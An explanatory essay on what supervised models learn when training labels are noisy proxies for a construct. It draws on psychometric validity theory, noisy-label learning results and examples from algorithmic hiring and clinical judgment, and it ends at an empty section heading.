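# What supervised models learn when labels are noisy proxies for the construct of interest

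## Constructs, labels and what a trained model predicts

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past cases with recorded answers so that it can predict the answers for new cases. In many applications, the recorded answer is only a stand-in for what the model's users want to know. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may have records of what patients' care cost, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime may have records of arrests. Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning because nobody can directly observe the traits they study, such as intelligence or anxiety. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from them.

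Hiring is one example. Suppose managers at a company rate each of its several hundred employees every year. A vendor asks the employees to play computer games and answer questions on video, trains a model to predict the ratings from the recordings, and sells the result as a measure of job performance. Applicants then complete the same games and questions, and the company ranks them by score. Similar products are on the market. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 19 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments and found eight that built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, with options including performance reviews, sales numbers and how long people stayed.

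Job performance is the *construct* here, the trait or state that the company wants to know but cannot observe directly. The manager's rating is the *label*, the recorded value that the vendor trains the model to predict. It is a *proxy label* because it stands in for the construct and at least sometimes differs from it. A *cue* is an observable feature that the model, or a human judge, can use to predict, such as reaction time in a game, choice of words, or a pause before an answer. A *reference measure* is a measure of the construct that is independent of the training label, so that someone can check the model against it. For a warehouse job, it might be a trial in which observers who have never seen the ratings score each employee on the main tasks. Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies lack good performance data of any kind. They also doubt that anyone can define an objective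 measure of a "good" employee, and they warn that job evaluations, the obvious substitute, can carry biases against minorities.

### What training produces

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels. With squared loss, the penalty for each case is the square of the difference between prediction and label. If 50 employees have identical cues, the model must predict the same number for all of them. If 20 of them have a rating of 3 and 30 have a rating of 4, the total penalty is smallest when the model predicts their mean, 3.6. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the manager would rehire the person, the usual choice is log loss, which rises steeply for confident mistakes. The best prediction is then the share of yeses in the group. Given enough data, a flexible model's output for each combination of cues approaches the average label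 of people who share those cues.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses this idealisation to analyse models trained on proxies. Real models only approximate it. Few employees share every cue with anyone else, so a model has to estimate the average rating from similar employees, and with only a few hundred ratings its estimates will be rough. More data of the same kind makes these estimates more accurate, but it doesn't close the gap between the average rating and job performance, because performance affects the training only through its influence on the ratings.

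Developers usually test a model on cases held out from training. If its predictions closely match the held-out ratings, that is evidence that it has learned a general pattern in the ratings rather than memorised the training cases. But the held-out ratings come from the same managers, with the same habits, so accuracy on them measures agreement with the label. Whether the predictions also agree with the construct depends on how ratings relate to performance, which the test does not measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which also uses manager reviews as an example, separates a measurement step, where the developer chooses a recorded quantity to represent the construct, from a prediction step, where the model learns to predict that quantity. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because the construct itself appears in no dataset.

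Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. In the hiring example, this model would identify exactly the applicants whom the company's managers would later rate highly. If the managers favour people who resemble them, a shortlist based on the model's predictions would favour those people too.

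A model trained on ratings may therefore recover the construct, if the errors in the ratings cancel out among similar employees. Its score then tracks performance even for people whose own managers misjudged them. But the model may instead combine cues that predict the rating, errors included, so that an applicant scores well for having whatever impresses managers. Held-out accuracy can be the same in both cases.

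Whether label errors cancel out depends on how they relate to the cues. *Random label error* is unrelated to the cues after accounting for the construct. A manager who has a bad week and marks everyone down produces this kind of error, because the recordings don't show the week of the review. *Systematic label error* is error that the cues predict. If managers overrate fluent talkers, those people will have higher average ratings than equally good colleagues, and a model that receives video can learn this difference.

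The same rating habit can act as random error or as a bias the model learns, depending on the model's inputs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in human labels into parts that come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. A manager's harshness is a stable tendency, but for the model it acts as random error as long as no input is related to who works under that manager. If the harsh manager runs the night shift and the inputs include a question about preferred working hours, the model can learn to predict lower ratings for people who prefer nights.

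Most real models probably fall somewhere between recovery and imitation, because ratings depend on more than performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists supervisors' liking of their subordinates and their prior expectations among the other influences. A single cue often relates both to performance and to these influences. In a sales job, fluency may help to sell the product and also charm the manager. The model's weight on fluency then combines both effects, in a proportion that can't be determined from the ratings alone and may differ between jobs or groups of people.

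### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a person who watches three hours of television a day may answer two hours on one survey occasion and four on another. For job performance ratings, a natural way to repeat the measurement is to have a second supervisor rate the same people. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* cites older estimates of around .52 for this kind of reliability. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives .68 for nonmanagerial jobs and advises against using any single overall figure. By these estimates, roughly a third to a half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings would not recur in another's.

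High reliability would not show that the ratings measure the intended construct, because two supervisors who both overrate tall employees will agree with each other. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct that its users take it to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account. A common way to validate a test was to correlate it with a *criterion*, an outcome or judgment that the tester accepted as the thing to predict. In supervised learning, the label serves as the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases in which no available criterion is fully adequate.

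Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure have "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient does not count dots and had seemed easy-going, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid after seeing him straighten a crooked desk blotter and considering some other facts. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to treat blotter-straightening as better evidence of rigidity than dot-counting. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the proper conclusion is that they share some common factor. Choosing the ratings as the criterion does not make them true, and the same applies to the labels that machine-learning researchers often call "ground truth".

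Cronbach and Meehl also described what better evidence would look like. They imagined a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another possible interpretation is that it measures academic aspiration. They then supposed that the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. The positive correlations fit the claim about anxiety, and the negligible ones count against the academic aspiration interpretation.

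Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if it tracks its own construct better than it tracks others. To examine both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures of different traits, even when the latter share a method. This is a demanding comparison because scores depend on the method as well as the trait, so a shared method can raise the correlation between measures of different traits.

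Ratings have a poor record of distinguishing one trait from another. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same four traits. Peer ratings of *different* traits correlated between .63 and .78, while peer ratings and test scores for the *same* trait correlated between .10 and .16. The association test's low reliabilities, .28 to .42, explain part of the gap. But ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, close to their reliabilities of .82 and .80, so the two ratings seem to have measured mostly the same thing. The likely cause is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific judgment. Edward Thorndike had pointed to such an effect in 1920, after finding a correlation of .63 between teachers' rated intelligence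 and voice quality. If a company trains one model on managers' ratings of leadership and another on the same managers' ratings of diligence, both models may mainly predict the managers' general impression of each employee.

Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between a hiring model's scores and held-out ratings from managers lies well towards the reliability end, because the scores are predictions of such ratings.

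### Deficient and contaminated criteria

Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations select and assess workers, met these difficulties in practice. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), hundreds of validation studies had made it increasingly clear by the middle of the twentieth century that researchers had taken much more care over their predictors than over the criteria. A literature on "the criterion problem" followed. Two of its terms describe what can be wrong with a label: *criterion deficiency*, where the criterion misses part of the construct, and *criterion contamination*, where it includes something else.

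The first volume, the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), illustrates both with grades from military training courses, which the US armed services had long used to validate their aptitude test. Because the grades came largely from written tests, they may have depended on verbal ability more than the job does (contamination) and left out the handling of equipment (deficiency). SIOP gives another example of contamination, in which a supervisor who knows that an employee had a top score on a selection test can rate that employee higher as a result, making the test appear to predict performance better than it does. Algorithmic hiring carries the same risk if a company shows its managers the model's scores and later retrains the model on their ratings.

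How much harm these faults do depends on the predictors, as Brogden and Taylor argued in 1950. The National Research Council follows them in holding that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictors, and deficiency when the missing part of the job is related to them. Under these conditions, the label error is systematic. If managers' ratings ignore help given to colleagues, and patience in one of the games is a sign of helpfulness, the model will give patience too little weight. A criterion can thus make one cue look more valuable than it is and another less, and the validation study will not reveal the error.

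A better criterion is hard to find. In 1949 Robert Thorndike described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selection or training, but it is an abstraction that no practical measure matches. The armed services' project came as close as most. It used hands-on tests in which soldiers performed actual job tasks, and treated these as the benchmark for cheaper measures. For Marine riflemen, the test-retest reliability of the tasks ranged from .17 for one of the two exercises with the squad automatic weapon to .73 for land navigation. The National Research Council therefore asked the same questions about deficiency and contamination of the hands-on tests as of any other measure. A reference measure can contain errors and still be useful, because its errors differ from the label's.

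### The vocabulary reaches machine learning

Computer scientists used little of this vocabulary until recently. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) wrote that computer science largely lacked measurement modelling, the social scientists' practice of stating and testing how observable data relate to a construct. They observed that social scientists assess reliability and validity, while computer scientists mostly look at prediction on new data. As a result, people easily confuse a construct with its *operationalisation*, the data or procedure that represents it. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms described in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between the two.

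Their examples include models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability seldom changes so fast, so the swing suggests that the scores are unreliable. Another teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which is a failure of convergence. A simpler example shows that error can be systematic even for height. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so a model with access to gender could learn part of the error.

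Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, including convergent, discriminant, content and predictive validity. Content validity, the counterpart of deficiency, is whether the operationalisation covers the whole construct. Predictive validity, which is easily confused with held-out accuracy, requires that scores predict a relevant quantity that was not used to build the measure. Jacobs and Wallach also caution that a score will correlate with other scores based on the same flawed proxy, which can create a false sense of security. For example, two vendors' models that both learn from managers' ratings are likely to agree even if those ratings are flawed.

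Later researchers have taken up the framework, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output. In education research, Anglin's *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (2025) draws on a related tradition and argues that validity can fail between the construct and the human label, and again between the label and the model's prediction. Anglin concludes that a supervised model can at best learn to replicate the human labels. This is right about errors that the labellers share and the cues predict, but too strict about random error, since an average of many managers' ratings can be a better guide to performance than any one manager's rating.

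Cronbach and Meehl had already described measures that came to be trusted over the judgments first used to validate them, and called this the "bootstraps" effect. People first valued the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, when a child scored high but the teacher had a low opinion of the child, psychologists looked for an explanation of the teacher's opinion. People came to trust the thermometer over touch because of evidence from other sources, not because its readings agreed more and more closely with the human sense of heat. Different observers obtained the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, the readings had an almost linear relation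 to the pressure of a gas, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury expands.

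## When label errors average out and when the model learns them

Any numerical label is the sum of the construct and an error, and the error has a part that the cues predict and a part that they don't:

label = construct + predictable error + random error

For employees who share the same cues, the predictable error is the average amount by which managers overrate or underrate them. The random error is the rest of each employee's rating error, so it averages zero within the group. With enough data, a flexible model's output approaches the group's average label, which is the group's average performance plus the predictable error. With perfect labels, the output would approach the group's average performance, but it would still miss differences between employees that the cues do not reveal.

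Suppose fluent talkers perform at 3.5 on average on a five-point scale, their managers overrate them by 0.4, and ratings within the group have a standard deviation of 1. An average of 25 ratings will typically miss the group's long-run average rating by 0.2, and an average of 2,500 ratings by 0.02. But the long-run average is 3.9, so more ratings only bring the model closer to a figure 0.4 too high. More ratings can, however, compensate for random error. If that error varies as much as performance does within the group, the company needs twice as many ratings to get the same precision as it would without that error.

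Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, analyzed label error in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the cues. If neither the cues nor the construct predicts the label error, training on the labels gives the same weights as training on the construct would. If a cue predicts the error even after accounting for the construct, its weight changes by the same amount. The model's mistakes about the construct then correlate with that cue, so they systematically affect some people more than others.

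The error may also depend on the construct itself. For example, managers who avoid extreme ratings mark good employees down and poor ones up. If the ratings spread out only 60% as much as performance does, every weight in a linear model shrinks to 60% of its proper size. The cues predict this error, but only because they predict performance, so the error compresses the scores and doesn't change the ranking of applicants.

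### Yes-or-no labels

With a yes-or-no label, the error always depends on the construct, because a true yes can only become a no and a true no can only become a yes. Suppose the label is whether a manager would rehire an employee, and the construct is whether the employee does the job well. Managers wrongly say no to 30% of good employees and wrongly say yes to 10% of poor ones. Among people with a certain combination of cues, a share *p* are good. The share who receive a yes, which the model's score approaches, is then

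0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.6*p* + 0.1

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the general formula, in which both error rates can vary from case to case.

In this example, a higher *p* always produces a higher score, so the ranking is correct. But the scores run from 0.1 to 0.7, and an applicant with a *p* of 0.5 scores only 0.4. If the company shortlists applicants who score above 0.5, it turns away everyone with a *p* between 0.5 and 0.67, although most of them would do the job well. A developer who knows the error rates can recover *p* by subtracting 0.1 from each score and dividing the result by 0.6.

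Now suppose managers on the night shift are harsher. They say no to 50% of good employees and, like the others, say yes to 10% of poor ones. If the model's inputs show who works nights, its score for those workers approaches 0.4*p* + 0.1. A night worker with a *p* of 0.6 scores 0.34, while a day worker with a *p* of 0.5 scores 0.40, so the model ranks the weaker candidate higher. Even a night worker who is certain to do the job well scores only 0.5. The ranking within each shift remains correct, so checking each shift separately would not reveal the problem.

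The reversal happens only if some cue is related to the shift. If no cue distinguishes the two shifts, and they are equally large and equally good, the model learns a single error rate of 40% for good employees. Every score then approaches 0.5*p* + 0.1, so the ranking is correct again.

### When classification and ranking survive

Menon and colleagues ask which patterns of label error leave a model's decisions unchanged. They assume that the two error rates sum to less than 1 for every case, so each label carries some information. They also assume that the model is flexible and has plenty of data.

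One of their results is that a model can still learn whether a case is more likely to be a yes or a no when some labels are wrong. The error rate can vary from case to case, but it must be below one half and the same for a true yes and a true no with the same cues. For example, annotators who sort blurry photographs might be as likely to miss a cat as to see one that isn't there. If the error rate is *f* and the true probability of a yes is *p*, the model's score approaches (1 − 2*f*)*p* + *f*. This is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is, so the errors pull scores towards 0.5 without moving them across it.

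When label errors are equally likely in both directions, they shift every cut-off except 0.5. Suppose a clinic wants to recall every patient whose true probability of illness is above 0.2. It would need a cut-off of 0.26 for patients with an error rate of 10% and 0.38 for those with an error rate of 30%, so it would have to know the error rates. If error rates differ between patients, the model can also rank them in the wrong order. A patient with a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 40% scores 0.58, which is lower than the 0.66 for a patient with a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate of 10%.

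For ranking, Menon and colleagues proved a result under stricter conditions. The error rates may depend on the cues only through a score that puts cases in the same order as *p* does. They must be highest where *p* is near 0.5 and must not increase as *p* moves towards 0 or 1. The error rate for a true yes minus the rate for a true no must also not increase as the score increases. Constant error rates, as in the first hiring example, meet these conditions. The night-shift example does not meet them, because a day worker and a night worker with the same *p* have different error rates.

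Menon and colleagues think it reasonable to expect human labellers to make more errors on harder cases. This pattern helps only if the cases people find hard are also the truly borderline ones. A quiet employee may be hard for a manager to judge and still be clearly good at the job.

Menon and colleagues also ran experiments with images of handwritten digits, after removing the least distinct cases. They reversed some of the training labels, mostly those of easily confused digits, and tested the models against the correct labels. With 30% of the training labels wrong, an ordinary regression model distinguished sixes from sevens with 94% accuracy, and a method suited to this kind of error reached 96%. With 45% wrong, these accuracies fell to 69% and 81%. A model can therefore be much more accurate than its labels. The same effect appears in models of clinicians' judgments and in language models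 trained on weaker models' labels. But Menon and colleagues chose the errors to satisfy their own conditions, so the experiment is not evidence that human errors satisfy them.

### What noisy labels alone cannot settle

In the night-shift example, the error rates depend on both the cues and the true answer. Im and Grigas (2023) analysed this general case in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They assume only that the two error rates never add up to more than some number *r* below 1, and that a model's accuracy on its training data approaches its accuracy on new data as the data grow. Training on noisy labels rather than correct ones then raises the share of wrong classifications by at most 3*r* plus a term that vanishes with more data. This upper limit is of little use when errors are common, since it passes 100% once *r* exceeds one third.

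Their lower limit matters more. For any learning method and any number of noisy labels, there are situations in which the expected share of wrong classifications is at least *r*/16 above the lowest possible share. This holds even if few cases are near the borderline and some cases have a certain answer. Both assumptions help when error rates are constant, the second because cases with a certain answer reveal the error rate. In the first hiring example, applicants who are certain to be good would score 0.7, so a developer could infer that managers miss 30% of good employees. If error rates vary, that figure may not apply to other applicants.

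The proof constructs two situations that produce identical labels. For example, suppose managers say yes to exactly half of the employees with certain cues. It could be that 62.5% of these employees are good and managers miss 20% of the good ones, or that 37.5% are good and managers wrongly approve 20% of the others. Both situations produce 50% yeses, so the company can't tell them apart by collecting more ratings. Yet it should accept such applicants in the first situation and reject them in the second. Im and Grigas concluded that learning in the general case requires either clean data or strong assumptions. This is a worst-case result, so a particular model trained on such labels may do better.

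Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, showed more precisely where noisy labels do lasting damage. For yes-or-no labels, they divide the label probability's distance from 0.5 by the true probability's distance from 0.5. They set this ratio to zero where the labels and the truth favour different answers, and more noisy data does not help there. In the first hiring example, this happens for applicants with a *p* between 0.5 and 0.67. Elsewhere, a lower ratio only slows learning. Halving it doubles one term in their upper bound on the error, and it takes four times as many labels to compensate. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method that uses only noisy labels does much better than training on the labels as they are.

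Methods that do better use additional information. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses known upper limits on the error rates. Suppose a developer knows that, whatever the cues, managers never miss more than 30% of good employees and never approve more than 10% of poor ones. If the scores are accurately estimated, most people whose cues give a score above 0.55 must be good, and most of those whose cues give a score below 0.35 must be poor. Between these values, the labels don't show whether most people are good or poor, so experts relabel a small random sample of these cases. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) instead estimates the error rates from a small set of cases that experts have checked, and uses the estimates to correct a much larger noisy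 set. The paper applies this method to diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Both approaches require somebody to know the right answer for at least some cases.

### Correlations with the label

For numerical scores, developers often report the correlation between a model's predictions and held-out labels. Suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.64 and their only error is random and unrelated to the construct. Then 64% of the variance in the labels comes from the construct, and the labels correlate 0.8 with it, since 0.8 is the square root of 0.64. A model that correlates 0.50 with the construct will correlate only 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the labels. The correlation with the labels understates how well the model predicts the construct because random error adds variance to the labels that no cue can predict.

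In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the reverse calculation, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. Here, 0.40 divided by 0.8 gives back 0.50. When both measures are unreliable, dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the correlation between their true values. The result depends on the reliability estimate. With the two published estimates for supervisors' ratings, 0.52 and 0.68, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.55 or 0.49.

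The calculation also depends on the kind of error. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists the assumptions: the error averages zero for every case, the errors in the two measures are independent, and no repetition of the measurement shifts all cases together. It also reports an example in which the errors in two scores for the same training examples correlated 0.28 when both scores came from one training run. The remedy was to take the two scores from different runs.

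For managers' ratings, the equivalent would be to train the model on one manager's ratings and test it on another's. This removes one manager's quirks but not any bias the two managers share. The same limit applies when researchers estimate reliability by splitting a set of measurements into halves and correlating them, because a bias that affects both halves raises their correlation and so inflates the reliability estimate. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) uses such half-scores to correct regression results, and notes that the correction rests on several assumptions.

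Suppose a label equals 0.6 × construct + 0.6 × bias + noise, where the three parts are independent. The construct and the bias each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.28, so the label's variance is 1. If one model predicts from the construct alone and another from the bias alone, each model's predictions correlate 0.6 with the label. The two models are equally accurate on held-out labels, even though the first measures the construct perfectly and the second is unrelated to it.

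Spearman's correction makes matters worse if the bias recurs every time the measurement is repeated. The label's reliability is then 0.72, and the correction raises both models' correlations with the label from 0.6 to 0.71, although their correlations with the construct are 1 and 0. A model that predicts the construct and the bias equally well has a correlation of 0.85 with held-out labels, so training will favour it over the other two. The correction raises this to 1.00, which would suggest a perfect measure, but the model's actual correlation with the construct is 0.71.

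### Errors in real annotations

Chew and colleagues distinguish three sources of real label error, and how much the error averages out depends on its source. If an annotator labels the same item on several days, errors from passing circumstances will largely cancel out. Errors from annotators' stable tendencies cancel only across many annotators, and only to the extent that those tendencies differ in direction. If something in an item leads most people to make the same error, further labels will repeat it. A model can also learn this kind of error, because its cause is in the input.

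Chew and colleagues measured the three kinds of error in a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had labeled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and written explanations again without knowing who had produced them.

One analysis defined an error as any departure from the consensus label. The odds of an error varied more between items than between annotators or between the two rounds, with standard deviations of 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22 on the log-odds scale. An item one standard deviation harder than average thus had about twice the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had odds about a third higher. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified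 ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Once the statistical model included ambiguity, features such as sentence length and shared words predicted almost nothing.

These results show that annotation errors have a structure, but a model trained on the labels would not necessarily learn them. A model learns an error only if annotators tend to depart from the consensus in the same direction, and the analysis predicts only how often they depart from it. The consensus also comes from the same annotators, so an error that most of them share counts as correct. The analysis would therefore miss these shared errors, which collecting more labels cannot remove.

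The pattern changed when an error was defined as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. Annotators then varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19, while items barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Chew and colleagues also analysed who accepted whose labels, and found that some pairs of annotators agreed more often than the items' difficulty and each person's general strictness would explain.

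Chew and colleagues take these findings as a sign that the annotators partly disagreed about what the right answer was. If so, the labels don't approximate a single construct, and a model trained on all of them approaches an average of the annotators' views. The researchers acknowledge other explanations, such as two annotators relying on the same shortcut, which would be a shared bias. The study covered one task and had four annotators, too few to estimate precisely how much annotators differ.

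### Measurement models with a latent outcome

A researcher who cannot observe the construct can include it in a statistical model as an unknown quantity, or *latent outcome*. One part of this measurement model describes how the construct depends on the cues, and another describes how the construct and the cues produce the label. The fitted model then predicts the construct instead of the label. But the data contain only cues and labels, which are not enough to determine some of the model's parameters. According to Mikhaeil and colleagues, the researcher has to supply reasonable values for those parameters, as well as the model's structure, including the distribution of the unobserved construct.

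In one example, Mikhaeil and colleagues predict diabetes from survey data. The label is whether a person reports a diagnosis, and people without health insurance are less likely to receive one. In their model, each person has a hidden severity of illness. A person has diabetes if the severity passes one threshold, but receives a diagnosis only if it passes a higher threshold, which is higher still for uninsured people. They also assume that nobody reports a diagnosis without having the disease. They use public health research on the prevalence of diabetes to adjust for the difference between insured and uninsured people.

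A made-up example shows why the survey alone could not provide this adjustment. Suppose 8% of insured people and 8% of uninsured people report a diagnosis. If doctors detect 80% of cases in both groups, 10% of each group have diabetes. If doctors detect only 50% of cases among the uninsured, 16% of uninsured people have diabetes. The survey answers are the same either way. When outside knowledge is limited, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher varies the assumed values to see how much the predictions change.

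Several labels for each case can replace some of this outside knowledge. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) developed a method for analysing AI-labelled data when there are no correct labels to check against. It needs at least three labels per case. Two yes-or-no labels are too few because they can combine in four ways, which gives only three independent proportions for estimating five unknowns (the share of cases that are truly positive and two error rates for each labeller). Three labels give seven independent proportions and seven unknowns.

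Each label must also carry some information about the true answer. The researcher needs a rule for which of the two hidden groups is positive, because the proportions fit equally well with the group names swapped. The rule might be that one chosen labeller says yes more often to true positives than to true negatives.

The most demanding assumption is that the labellers' errors are independent among cases with the same true answer and the same observed features. The assumption allows labellers to share a bias if the observed features account for it. For example, if three managers all overrate fluent talkers and the data record fluency, the method can estimate their error rates separately for fluent and quiet employees. A model trained directly on their ratings could not do this. But if all three have heard the same office gossip, and the data do not record it, their errors will agree and the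 method will treat this agreement as evidence about performance. Egami and Shin cite research in which language models' errors correlated even among cases with the same true label. They recommend using models from different families, and offer a test of the assumption for researchers who have more than three labels.

Another option is to add proxies that the source of the bias does not influence. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes a method that uses such proxies to recover a true outcome from a systematically biased measurement. In a warehouse, a scanner's count of packed parcels might work, because a manager's liking for a worker doesn't change the count unless the manager gives favourites the easier orders.

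## Psychologists' diagnoses and models of their judgments

A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to judge by telephone how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, and only occasionally learns what happened afterwards. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such judgments could become more accurate without any records of outcomes. The idea was to fit a model to the psychologist's judgments and use it in the psychologist's place. The judgments are the labels, and the hope is that the model will be more accurate than they are.

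Testing this required a task with recorded outcomes. Paul Meehl, co-author of the classic account of construct validity, had collected results from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire, for 861 patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. The clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (emotionally disturbed but still in touch with reality). Meehl gave each patient's profile of 11 scores to 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience, who rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

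For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings and 0.31 for the models' predictions. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than their psychologist, and the other four were less accurate by at most 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologist.

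The gain was small compared with the differences between psychologists, whose correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46.

### The lens model

Goldberg analysed the result with the *lens model*, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain it, both the truth and a person's judgment of it depend on the same cues, and the judgment is accurate to the extent that the two depend on the cues in the same way. The scheme fits a psychologist reading test scores as well as an interviewer who judges personality from speech and gestures. In the 1960s, psychologists gave it a mathematical form:

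accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. The other quantities come from two linear regressions on the cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the judgments. *R*ₑ is the correlation between the truth and its predictions, and measures how well a linear rule can predict the truth. *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their predictions, and measures how closely the judge follows a linear rule. *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and measures how well the judge's linear rule matches the best linear rule. *C* is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. It is positive if, for example, the judge correctly treats some combination of scores as more informative than the separate scores would suggest.

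The equation has two terms because each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all the cues. The judgments and the truth can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their remainders. The outputs of a model of the judge are the predicted part of the judgments, with no remainder, so the model's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

Suppose the best linear rule for predicting the truth from the cues correlates 0.5 with the truth, the linear rule that best fits the judge correlates 0.8 with the judge's ratings, the two rules' predictions correlate 0.7, and *C* is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the model's is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The gain comes from removing the judge's inconsistency, which acts as random label error. The model keeps the judge's wrong weights, which are a systematic label error. With the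 right weights, its accuracy would be 0.5.

The judge can also be more accurate than the model. If *C* were 0.2, the judge's accuracy would rise to 0.38 while the model's stayed at 0.35, because a linear model discards valid non-linear judgment along with the noise.

Both effects appear in Goldberg's data. On average, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77, *G* was 0.68 and *C* was 0.08, so the first term of the equation was 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Replacing the psychologists with models raised the first term to 0.31 but eliminated the second, so the net gain was only about 0.03.

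Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, later identified some of what the linear models had missed. One strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a patient with one very high and one low score on the psychotic scales was more likely to be psychotic than a patient with two middling scores. Psychologists whose ratings more strongly reflected this spread between scores tended to have more accurate non-linear judgment. A more flexible model could learn such a rule from the ratings.

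Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes inconsistency, and it worked better than modelling them one at a time. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33, since there was little inconsistency left to remove. But *G* was still only 0.72 for the averaged ratings, so the remaining mismatch must come largely from the psychologists' shared beliefs about the scales. Cronbach and Gleser had pointed out this danger in a 1965 book that Goldberg quoted.

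The best psychologists could not be identified from the ratings alone. Psychologists who followed a linear rule more closely were neither more nor less accurate. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group average did about as well as the average, while models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse.

### Graduate grades and other tasks

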